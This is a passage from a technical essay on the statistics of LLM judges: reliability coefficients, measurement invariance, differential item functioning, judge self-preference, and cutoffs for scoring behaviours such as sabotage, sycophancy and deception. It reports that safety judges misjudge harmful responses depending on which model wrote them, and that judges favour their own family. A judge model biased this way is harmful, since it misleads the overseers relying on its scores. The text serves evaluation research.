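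Halo was easy to reduce. Asking for each of the five marks in a separate call cut the typical halo figure from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap judges, although one didn't improve. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements for each criterion as its main method.

Asking each question in a separate call can also change a judge's severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol did this with their hate speech questions, most models kept roughly the same severity, but MiniMax M2.5 became more inclined to flag, by 0.63 logits. A team that splits up its judge's prompt to reduce halo should recheck its cutoffs.

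### Why reliability figures don't compare

A team without human labels may check its judge with a reliability coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that it can calculate from the judge's scores alone. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why similar coefficients, such as 0.85 for sycophancy and 0.84 for sabotage, don't establish that the judge works equally well on both behaviours.

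In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 1 on both sycophancy and sabotage. If sycophancy varies widely between responses, with a true variance of 6, the reliability is 6/(6 + 1), or 0.86. If nearly all the sabotage responses are harmless and the true variance is 0.5, the reliability is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33. The judge is equally accurate on both behaviours, but its reliability looks much worse on sabotage because the true scores vary less.

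Zhu demonstrated the problem with 210 short answers to science questions. Each answer had a checklist of ten points that it might or might not contain, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which were there. Because Zhu had constructed the answers, the correct verdicts were known. The coefficient was KR-20, a standard measure for yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

K is the number of checklist points, p_j is the share of answers that get a yes on point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the judge. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts, which were wrong 4.72% of the time, and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same mediocre reliability.

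Zhu then simulated other sets of answers, keeping the error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer was equally likely to contain each point, and rose to 0.68 when some answers were much more complete than others. KR-20 was also about the same for a judge with a 10% error rate (0.451) and one with a 20% error rate that graded a more varied set of answers (0.457).

Errors can also raise the coefficient. Haiku's mistakes clustered within answers, and its KR-20 was 0.522. If the mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have averaged 0.470. KR-20 rises in the same way whether a judge is repeatedly too generous to one answer or that answer is really better. Halo also raises it, so a judge with a strong halo can have a higher reliability than one that considers each criterion separately.

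The same caution applies to more elaborate statistical models. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, estimated the reliability of seven judges separately for each criterion. Reliability ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 for the relevance of news summaries, but from 0.34 to 0.53 for the understandability of chat replies. Choi and colleagues treat a figure below 0.7 as a sign that a model isn't fit to judge. Zhu objects that the figure depends partly on how much the samples differ. The length of the scale also matters. Understandability was a yes-or-no question, while relevance had five possible scores. GPT-4o's reliability for the naturalness of chat replies rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one.

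Zhu recommends also calculating the coefficient on the correct labels, which shows the value an error-free judge would have produced on the same responses. Claims about the judge itself should be based on its error rates against those labels, because the KR-20 of 0.52 doesn't show that Haiku is too lenient. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so a gate based on its scores would pass too many answers.

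## Testing whether a rubric works alike for every target model

A judge can use its scale the same way for honesty and warmth and still treat two target models differently. For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, are equally honest but write differently. When unsure of a figure, Model A writes "I'm not certain about this", while Model B gives a range. Human readers find both replies candid, but the honesty rubric includes the criterion "says when it is unsure", and the judge usually credits only Model A with meeting it. The warmth rubric has no criterion that depends on style in this way.

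Both models average 7 for warmth, but Model A averages 8 for honesty and Model B averages 6. Model B therefore looks friendly but not very truthful, and it fails on honesty with a pass mark of 7. The difference in honesty scores comes entirely from how the judge applies one criterion. A team should therefore test each rubric across target models before comparing the models' trait profiles.

### Levels of measurement invariance

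A test has measurement invariance if people with equal standing on the construct have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal definition, which Meredith set out in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the construct, y is a particular level of it, and g is the group, which for a judged rubric is the target model. F gives the probability of a score at or below each value. If an honesty rubric is invariant, someone who already knows how honest a response is can't predict its score any better by learning which model wrote it.

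Researchers usually test this in stages, using a factor model:

X_ig = α_ig + λ_ig ξ + ε_ig

X_ig is the score on criterion i for a response from model g. The intercept α is the average score when the construct ξ is zero. The loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of the construct. The residual ε is the part of the score that the construct doesn't explain. Each level of invariance requires more of these terms to match across models.

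| Level | What has to match across target models | What a team can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria go with which construct | Only the general structure, not scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the construct relates to other things, such as conversation length |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The models' average standing on the construct |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Raw scores, including the share above a cutoff |

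*Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, describes the comparisons that metric and scalar invariance permit. A cutoff on raw scores also needs strict invariance, which requires equal residual variances across models. Suppose responses with a given amount of sycophancy score 5 on average whichever model wrote them, but the residual standard deviation is 1 for Model A and 2 for Model B. Scalar invariance holds because the averages match. If the scores are roughly normal, about 2% of Model A's responses with that amount of sycophancy will score 7 or above, compared with 16% of Model B's.

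To test the levels, researchers first fit a model with separate parameters for each group. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, then the residual variances, and check how much worse the model fits each time. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect and, by convention, a drop of more than 0.01 counts as a failure.

Human surveys often pass the metric test and fail the scalar one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested a scale of public support for military AI in nine countries. With a single factor, the scale passed at the metric level (fit dropped by 0.002) but failed at the scalar level (0.015). Splitting it into two factors reduced the scalar drop to 0.009, just inside the limit of 0.01. The further drop at the strict level was well over 0.01 with one factor or two, so a fixed cutoff on that scale would be hard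 to defend across countries. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) found that loadings were generally comparable between groups but response thresholds, which replace intercepts when answers are ordered categories, were not.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, estimated the loadings, and compared them with loadings from a sample of 470 people. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (0.24).

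This is good evidence against reading GPT-4's answers as a human personality profile, but it isn't a full test of invariance. The researchers compared loadings from a principal components analysis instead of fitting one model to both groups with equality constraints. They also had to drop 18 items to which GPT-4 always gave the same answer. Finally, 100 runs of one model differ mainly through random sampling, whereas 100 people differ in their personalities. The loadings might therefore have differed even if the items measured the same thing in both groups.

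### Passing on each trait separately

The definition of invariance covers one construct across several groups, so it does not relate a score for honesty to a score for warmth.

Suppose the honesty rubric gives a 7 to any reply with one minor omission, while the warmth rubric gives a 7 only to exceptionally kind replies. If neither score depends on which model wrote the reply, both rubrics pass this test at every level, but a cutoff of 7 is still lenient for honesty and strict for warmth. The team can compare Model A with Model B on either behaviour, but it can't conclude that Model A is more honest than it is warm.

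Each trait's rubric must work alike for every target model before the traits can share a cutoff, but meeting this condition isn't enough to justify sharing one. If an honesty score of 7 represents a different level of honesty in Model A than in Model B, no single warmth score can match it for both models.

### Rubric criteria in place of exam questions

Invariance can fail on one criterion while the others work well. Exam boards have methods for finding this kind of failure in individual questions, where it is called differential item functioning (DIF). DIF occurs when test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting a question right. For example, a maths question with a wordy set-up may show DIF against pupils who are still learning the language.

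In a judged evaluation, responses correspond to test-takers, rubric criteria to questions, and families of target models to groups. One family is the reference group and another is the comparison group, which psychometricians call the focal group.

Two model families can meet a criterion at different rates without any differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose responses with low overall honesty meet the criterion 20% of the time and responses with high overall honesty meet it 80% of the time, whichever family they come from. If 80 of the reference family's 100 responses are in the high group and only 20 of the comparison family's 100 are, the reference family meets the criterion 68% of the time and the comparison family 32%. The criterion is working properly, and the gap comes from a real difference in honesty, which psychometricians call "impact".

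### A worked Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel method divides responses into bands, or strata, with similar overall scores, and compares the model families within each band. In an invented example, a team wants to test the criterion "says when it is unsure" in an honesty rubric with 11 yes-or-no criteria. The team sorts responses by how many of the other 10 criteria they meet.

| Other criteria met | Family | Meets the criterion | Doesn't meet it |
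|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Reference | 20 | 30 |
| 0–5 | Comparison | 10 | 40 |
| 6–10 | Reference | 40 | 10 |
| 6–10 | Comparison | 30 | 20 |

The method combines the bands into a common odds ratio:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each band, A and B are the reference family's counts for meeting and not meeting the criterion, C and D are the comparison family's, and N is the total. The low band adds 20 × 40 / 100 = 8 to the numerator and 30 × 10 / 100 = 3 to the denominator. The high band adds 40 × 20 / 100 = 8 to the numerator and 10 × 30 / 100 = 3 to the denominator. The common odds ratio is therefore 16/6, or 2.67. Among responses with similar overall scores, the reference family's odds of meeting the criterion are 2.67 times the comparison family's.

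The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs large American exams, converts the ratio to its delta scale:

delta = −2.35 × ln(α)

Here delta is about −2.3, and the minus sign means that the criterion is harder for the comparison family. ETS sorts the results into three categories:

- A (negligible): delta is smaller than 1 in size, or doesn't differ significantly from zero.
- B (moderate): everything between A and C.
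- C (large): delta is at least 1.5 in size and is also significantly greater than 1 in size.

The significance condition stops a small sample from producing an alarming label by chance. In the example, the standard error of delta is about 0.76, so delta is three standard errors from zero and 1.72 standard errors beyond 1. The criterion only just falls in category C, whose one-sided 5% test requires delta to be 1.645 standard errors beyond 1.

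A criterion in category C may still have little effect on the total. The comparison family is 20 percentage points less likely to meet this one in both bands, which lowers its average total by 0.2 points out of 11. Five such criteria would lower it by a full point if they all disadvantaged the same family.

Testing many criteria also produces false flags. With 11 independent tests at the 5% level, a rubric with no DIF has a 43% chance of at least one significant result. The team can use a stricter significance level for each test, or simulate data without DIF to see how large the biggest difference tends to be by chance.

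### Gaps that change along the scale

In the worked example, the odds ratio is 2.67 in both bands, so the DIF is uniform. In non-uniform DIF, the gap changes with the overall score and may reverse. The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss a reversal because the opposite gaps cancel out.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds. When a criterion has several ordered scores, such as 1 to 5, the team uses the ordinal version:

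log(P(X ≥ k) / P(X < k)) = c_k + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

The left side is the log odds that a response gets a score of k or higher, and c_k sets how easy that score is to reach. S is the score used for matching. G is 0 for the reference family and 1 for the comparison family. β₂ measures uniform DIF and β₃ measures non-uniform DIF.

Suppose S runs from 0 to 10, β₂ is −1.5 and β₃ is 0.3. At S = 2, the comparison family's log odds are 0.9 lower than the reference family's, so its odds are 0.41 times as high. At S = 5, the two families have equal odds. At S = 8, the comparison family's log odds are 0.9 higher, so its odds are 2.46 times as high. A rubric like this is too strict with the comparison family's worst responses and too lenient with its best.

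The usual test fits three versions of the model: one with only S, one that adds G, and one that also adds their interaction. The team compares each version with the previous one, using the same likelihood-ratio test it uses to check for shared thresholds. When a version adds one term, the 5% critical value is 3.84. The team should also set a minimum effect size so that it doesn't flag trivial differences.

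The ordinal version assumes that the gap between families is the same at every step of the scale. If the judge treats the families differently only when deciding between a 6 and a 7, the ordinal version understates the difference at that step. A team with a cutoff of 7 should therefore also run the binary version, with "7 or above" as the outcome.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used both methods to compare chatbots with people. They ran six chatbots 20 times on each of two tests, a chemistry test that 931 school students had answered and a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 test-takers. Binary logistic regression, with a minimum effect size, flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 and 29, respectively.

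For all 20 questions that both methods flagged, the two sets of results disagree about whether students or chatbots have the advantage. A reversed label in one of the analyses seems more likely than a real disagreement. On chemistry question 6, for example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct, but the Mantel-Haenszel results list it as favouring chatbots. Teams can easily make this mistake when a high score is good on some rubrics and bad on others, so they should check the direction of each flag against the raw rates.

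### Choosing what to match on

Both methods compare responses that are supposed to be equally honest, so their results are only as reliable as the score used to match those responses. This is usually the rest score, the total on all criteria except the one being tested. Excluding that criterion stops it from influencing which responses are matched.

If other criteria also favour one family, the rest score is wrong too. The team therefore needs anchor criteria that work alike for both families, but it can identify them only by testing for DIF. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2024) describes this circularity and the traditional way around it, purification. The analyst assumes every item is free of DIF, tests each one, removes the flagged items from the matching score and tests again. Purification can work well if few items have DIF, but when about a quarter or more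 are biased in the same direction, it wrongly flags too many items.

Halpin's robust alternative requires no anchors. The analyst estimates how difficult each item is in each group, then looks for the shift that most items share. Suppose seven of the 11 honesty criteria are 0.5 logits harder for the comparison family and the other four are 1.5 logits harder. The method takes 0.5 as the real difference in honesty and flags the other four. A plain average would give 0.86, which would make the seven unbiased criteria appear to favour the comparison family.

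The method relies on fewer than half of the criteria having DIF. If six of the 11 criteria were biased by the extra logit, it could treat 1.5 as the real difference and flag the five unbiased criteria. With a rubric of four or five criteria, two biased ones are enough to make its results unreliable.

Human readers can propose anchors before anyone sees the results. "Reports a test result that matches the log" is a better candidate than "sounds candid", because a model's style has less effect on the score. The team should then repeat the analysis with a different set of anchors and be wary of any flag that disappears.

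### The closest study

No published study seems to have tested the criteria of a judge-scored behavioural rubric for differential item functioning (DIF) across families of target models. Choi and colleagues used item response theory to study judges' reliability, but they leave DIF analysis of judge biases, such as self-preference, to future work.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals, comes closest to testing whether a rubric works alike for every target model. It analyses results from HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful content. Two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had scored the replies of 81 target models, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score. The study treats the models as test-takers and 398 prompts as the test items, so it tests whether prompts, rather than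 rubric criteria, work alike across models.

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When they matched models on a single refusal score, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 13 prompts and logistic regression flagged 17. They then matched the models separately within three prompt types: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. One flag remained under Mantel-Haenszel and two under logistic regression.

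Much of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from treating several behaviours as one. Whether a model can reproduce a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorised the text, which has little to do with how it handles a request for a weapon. Two models can have the same overall score but quite different scores on each behaviour. Stewart and colleagues don't claim that developers are really alike, because the narrower scores come from the same prompts and can absorb a real difference between developers.

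Some safety scores conflict even more directly. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight benchmarks and found that models with high scores on HarmBench tended to have low scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (the correlation was between −0.67 and −0.77). Matching models on the total of these two scores would pair a model that refuses nearly everything with one that refuses hardly anything, and most of the prompts would then be flagged as working differently for the two models. A team testing an honesty rubric should match models on honesty, not on an overall safety or quality score.

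Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models (average pass rate 78%) with open ones (51%). Despite this large gap, the comparison produced no flags under their strict limit.

### When the judge favours a family on every criterion

Anchors can't reveal a bias that all the criteria share. Suppose one family's fluent style raises its standing with the judge by one logit on every criterion. The rest score rises along with the criterion under test, so the matched groups look alike and no criterion stands out. Halpin's method would also report the bias as a real difference of one logit, with no DIF. To detect such a bias, the team needs evidence from outside the judge's scores.

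If people rate the same responses as the judge, the team can compare responses with the same human rating and check whether the judge still scores one model family higher. The human ratings have to be reliable, though. If one family really is more honest, rating errors mean that its replies rated 5 will tend to be a little better than 5, and the other family's a little worse. A fair judge will then score the more honest family higher at the same human rating, and will appear to favour it.

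This would be a bigger problem for some traits than others. The human and judge ratings that Contreras collected on single responses correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, so matching on human ratings looks more feasible for guardedness.

The software package *aiDIF*, from causalfragility-lab, builds on Halpin's method to separate the DIF already present in human scores from any that an AI scorer adds. It compares the difficulty gap between groups under human scoring with the gap under AI scoring. If a criterion is 0.6 logits harder for one model family when people score it and 1.4 logits harder when the AI judge does, the judge has added 0.8 logits. If the gap is equally large under both, the judge has reproduced the human gap without adding bias. The package is designed for essays and short answers, and its documentation reports no results from real evaluations.

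A team can also change a response's style without changing its content. Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025) did this with 5,875 school essays in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*. They told GPT-4o to grade each essay on content and ignore language errors, then had it grade the essays again with spelling mistakes or Spanish words inserted. For comparison, they also had it grade the unchanged essays twice.

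The altered essays' scores generally fell by more than the repeat grading would explain, and spelling mistakes caused the largest drops. Among the weakest quarter of essays, the average change was small, but individual scores moved a lot in both directions. When 40% of the eligible words were changed to Spanish cognates, one essay's score fell from 0.45 to 0 on a scale of 0 to 1, and another's rose from 0.15 to 0.60. Many essays can therefore switch between pass and fail even when the average hardly changes.

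For the honesty rubric, the team could rewrite Model B's ranges as "I'm not certain" and see whether the scores rise. Readers should confirm that the rewrites are exactly as candid as the originals, because if they aren't, a higher score may be correct.

### A better model or a biased judge?

Judges often give higher scores to models from their own family, which might be bias or might mean that the family's models are good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on the comparison used. Judges from four families chose between pairs of answers from the same four families, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge assessed its own answers.

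The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average support of 0.62, where 0.5 is neutral, and the other families' answers 0.46. The other three judges also scored Qwen's answers above neutral, at 0.544 on average, so the Qwen judge's extra support was only 0.076, less than half of the 0.16 gap between its own scores. The Yi judge's extra support was also 0.076, because it gave Yi's answers 0.497 while the other judges gave them 0.421. Its own scores don't show this difference, since it gave the other families' answers 0.501.

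Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge j gives to candidate family c as:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is the judge's general tendency, b_c is the quality of the candidate's answers and γ_jc is the extra support specific to that pairing. Comparing one judge's scores for different families mixes b_c with γ_jc, whereas comparing different judges' scores for the same answers isolates γ_jc. The naive measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers, so it mostly measured quality.

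*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar problem. Models that every judge scored highly also scored themselves highly. An analysis that allowed for differences between the 10 judges found no significant self-preference on average.

Despite these results, judges can still favour their own model family. In Awuni and colleagues' study, all four families received between 3 and 8 percentage points of extra support from their own judge. Familiarity may be part of the cause, because the judges predicted their own family's text more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. A rubric that leaves room for style may increase the influence of familiarity.

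For rubrics, the best evidence comes from criteria that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used coding problems where each criterion was a unit test. They counted how often a judge marked a failed test as passed, then divided the rate for the judge's own code by the rate for code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly.

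GPT-5 might write code whose faults are harder to spot, but this explains only part of the gap. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how difficult it was to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell but remained between about 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

The bias also varied between criteria, which would distort a trait profile. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. The bias differed between model families too. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, while the two Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models. The verdicts treated as correct on HealthBench came from a majority vote of five judges, so these figures are less certain than the coding ones.

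Using a judge from a model family unrelated to the target's avoids the most obvious problem, self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from several families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. With either approach, the rubric may still happen to suit one model's style.

A flagged item can also reflect a real difference in how models respond. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked at language models' answers to maths problems in English and 10 other languages. On average, 48% of the problems it tested showed significant DIF relative to English. These problems have fixed answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the differences. If a criterion about admitting mistakes shows DIF against one model family, someone has to read the responses to tell whether the judge is missing the admissions or the models aren't making them.

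### Few models and many repeats

An evaluation can have thousands of responses but few target models. Stewart and colleagues compared developers using 32 models split into three ability bands, or about 11 per band. Many of the models were also closely related, which they note may have inflated the number of flags.

Estimates from so few models are also unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models, which is a lot for this field. They fitted a statistical model to data from half of the models, picked the 25 items that best separated strong models from weak ones, and checked those items on the other half. On one benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their apparent power to separate models. Adding constraints that discourage extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

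Treating responses as the test-takers gives a larger sample, but responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. If the 200 responses in the worked example came from a small set of prompts and contained only as much information as 100 independent responses, the standard error of delta would rise from 0.76 to 1.07, and the criterion would drop from category C to category B. If they contained only as much information as 50, the standard error would be about 1.5, delta would no longer differ significantly from zero, and the criterion would be in category A.

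To allow for this, the team can resample whole prompts, with all the responses to each, instead of single responses, as Awuni and colleagues did for their overall estimate. This makes the result more reliable for the models tested, but it doesn't show that the result applies to a family's next model. For that, the team needs several models from each family and should check whether one of them alone caused the flag.

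A placebo test can show how often the whole procedure gives false alarms. Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen students and reran the analysis 50 times on each test. Students can't have DIF against a random sample of themselves, so every flag was false. Mantel-Haenszel flagged several questions in 8% to 10% of the runs. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam but flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of the runs. Scores on those three barely correlated with the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11), so the researchers recommend analysing only questions with a correlation of at least 0.20.

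The placebo groups contained 60 different students, whereas the chatbot group contained repeated runs of six chatbots. The test therefore probably understates the false alarms in the real comparison. An evaluation team could get a better estimate by splitting one family's models into two made-up families, keeping all of each model's responses together. If the honesty rubric shows as much DIF between the made-up families as between the real ones, the team has no good evidence that the rubric favours either real family.

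## How a misplaced cutoff distorts comparisons between traits

Readers of an evaluation usually compare observed rates. They conclude that a model flatters more than it deceives, or that a new version has become more honest but no less pushy. One misplaced cutoff invalidates some of these conclusions but not others.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

A judge's flags consist of the true cases it catches and the non-cases it flags by mistake. If π is the true rate:

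observed rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (false-positive rate)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies this formula to exam answers that a language model marks right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer correct, so that any model's measured accuracy is 100%.

In a hypothetical example, a model sabotages 10% of its tasks and flatters users in 10% of its replies. With a shared cutoff of 7, the judge catches 90% of the true cases of each behaviour, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other tasks as sabotage and 12% of the other replies as sycophancy.

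| | True cases caught | Mistaken flags | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 10% × 90% = 9% | 90% × 2% = 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Sycophancy | 10% × 90% = 9% | 90% × 12% = 10.8% | 19.8% |

A bar chart would show nearly twice as much sycophancy as sabotage, although the true rates are the same. More than half of the sycophancy flags are mistakes.

The error in the observed rate depends on the true rate. A model that never flattered would have an observed sycophancy rate of 12%, and one that always flattered would have a rate of 90%. With these error rates, false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is about 55% for sycophancy and 17% for sabotage. The judge overstates true rates below those points and understates true rates above them.

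A misplaced cutoff also distorts measurements of progress. Suppose the developer retrains the model and halves both true rates, from 10% to 5%. The observed rate of sabotage falls from 10.8% to 6.4%, a drop of 41%, while the observed rate of sycophancy falls from 19.8% to 15.9%, a drop of 20%. The training worked equally well on both behaviours, but the developer might now spend another month on sycophancy.

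### The same gap at two cutoffs

Better judging would fix that example, but comparisons can mislead even with a perfect judge. Suppose two models' scores follow a normal curve with the same spread, and Model B averages half a standard deviation above Model A on both sycophancy and deception. The sycophancy cutoff is at Model A's average for sycophancy, while the deception cutoff is two standard deviations above Model A's average for deception.

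| | Model A | Model B | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50% | 69% | 19 | 1.4 |
| Deception | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.9 |

Model B is the same distance above Model A on sycophancy and deception. But readers will conclude that Model B's main problem is sycophancy if they subtract the rates, or deception if they divide them.

Moving a curve up by half a standard deviation pushes the responses just below the cutoff over it. If the cutoff is near the middle of the curve, many responses cross it, so the gap in percentage points is large. If the cutoff is far out in the tail, few responses cross it, but Model A had hardly any flagged responses to begin with, so the ratio is large. With the cutoff at three standard deviations, the rates would be 0.13% and 0.62%, a gap of about half a percentage point and a ratio of 4.6.

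Ratios also depend on whether the team reports the share of replies that are deceptive or the share that are not. Deceptive shares of 2.3% and 6.7% differ almost threefold, but the corresponding non-deceptive shares, 97.7% and 93.3%, look nearly equal.

American schools had this problem under No Child Left Behind, a federal law that judged them by the share of pupils who scored "proficient". *The Problem with "Proficiency"* (Ho, 2008) sets out the limitations of that statistic, and *Why We Shouldn't Rely on Passing Rates to Measure Academic Achievement* (Eduwonkette, 2008) gives a real example from New York's English test. Between 2007 and 2008, average scores in grades 3, 5 and 8 each rose by 2 points, about 0.05 standard deviations, but the passing rate rose by widely different amounts in the three grades. Statewide, the average stayed at 661 while the passing rate rose from 68% to 71%.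 That can happen if pupils just below the pass mark gain a little and other pupils lose a little.

### Which comparisons survive

Ranking two models on one behaviour is often safe. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the mistaken flags largely cancel when the team subtracts one observed rate from the other:

observed gap = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true gap

The measured gap is smaller than the true gap, but it has the same sign as long as the judge flags true cases more often than non-cases. In the sabotage example, the judge flags 90% of true cases and 2% of non-cases, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 10 × (0.90 − 0.02), or 8.8 points.

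The condition of equal error rates is easy to break, though. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a company compares two versions of a product. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the true share of good outputs is 63% for the old version and 65% for the new one. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the observed improvement is 1.7 points. If the judge is just 3 points less sensitive to good outputs from the new version, the observed result is a decline of 0.25 points. Testing more outputs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

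The sensitivity error has such a large effect there because good outputs are common. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10%, losing 3 points of sensitivity on one model would shift its observed rate by only 0.3 points, but adding 3 points to its false-positive rate would shift it by 2.7. A team that compares models on rare behaviours should therefore worry most about whether the judge has a higher false-positive rate on one of them.

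Fiedler found a reversal in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but by the raw verdicts of two judge models it was 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them. For the judge Mistral Large, the multiplier in the formula above was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were close to useless. These were exam answers, not behaviours, and they were hard to judge, but the two models and the test were ordinary.

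Even with a perfect judge, the ranking of two models can depend on the cutoff if one model's scores vary more than the other's. Suppose Model A's sycophancy scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and Model B's average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2. At a cutoff of 5, the sycophancy rates are 50% for Model A and 40% for Model B. At a cutoff of 7, they are 2% and 11%. Both rankings are correct, because Model A flatters more often but Model B is more likely to flatter badly.

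Ranking two behaviours within one model is much less reliable than comparing two models on one behaviour, because the measurement errors don't cancel. The tests for sycophancy and sabotage each have their own sensitivity, false-positive rate, scenarios and cutoff. Unless the two cutoffs mean the same thing, the claim that a model is more prone to sycophancy than to sabotage is hard to interpret, even when the numbers are right.

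People also compare the shapes of profiles, as when they say that Model B's particular weakness, compared with Model A, is sycophancy. This compares the gap between the models on one trait with the gap on another, so it is valid only if the judge treats both models alike and the two cutoffs mean the same thing. Suppose Model B's true rate is 10 points higher than Model A's on both sycophancy and sabotage. If the judge's multiplier is 0.78 for sycophancy but 0.48 for sabotage, because it misses half of the sabotage, the observed gaps are 7.8 and 4.8 points. Model B then seems to have a particular problem with sycophancy. A test for bias between the models would not detect this error, because the judge treats them identically.

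### When judge error passes for a difference between models

For safety tests, the most direct evidence on unequal errors comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), an audit covering four openly available models' responses to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or above counting as harmful. The researchers compared those ratings with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges.

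For part of the analysis, the researchers used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On requests that nobody had disguised or altered, one judge correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Only the model being tested differed between the two results.

If a judge wrongly flags harmless responses more often for one model than for another, the models can appear to differ in safety when they don't. In an invented example, two models each give harmful responses 10% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90% of these for both. It also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless responses and 15% of the second's. The observed rates of harmful responses are then 13.5% and 22.5%, a gap of 9 percentage points between two equally safe models.

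The judges' accuracy also varied with the kind of harm in the request. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, average accuracy rose to 70%. A judge whose accuracy varies by harm would distort comparisons between a model's scores on different harms, as well as the model's rank among other models.

Moving the cutoff wouldn't have made these judges accurate, because no cutoff works well, for one behaviour or for several, if a judge can't put responses in the right order. The researchers calculated how often a judge gave a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For one judge reading Llama's responses, it happened between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on how the testers had made the request.

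The audit probably makes the judges look worse than they would in everyday use. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. For the same reason, the audit gives little information about harmful responses that a first judge would miss. Part of the gap between 45% and 58% could also come from which difficult responses each model happened to contribute. The judges are also old (one builds on Llama 2), so we can infer little about a current frontier model from their exact accuracies. The finding that a judge's errors depend on who wrote the response is more likely to carry over, since Fiedler found the same with newer judges and a different task.

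### What Claude Opus 4.5's profile supports

When Anthropic released Bloom, it published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 on the four benchmark behaviours. All four use the cutoff of 7.

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.5 | Some other models | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
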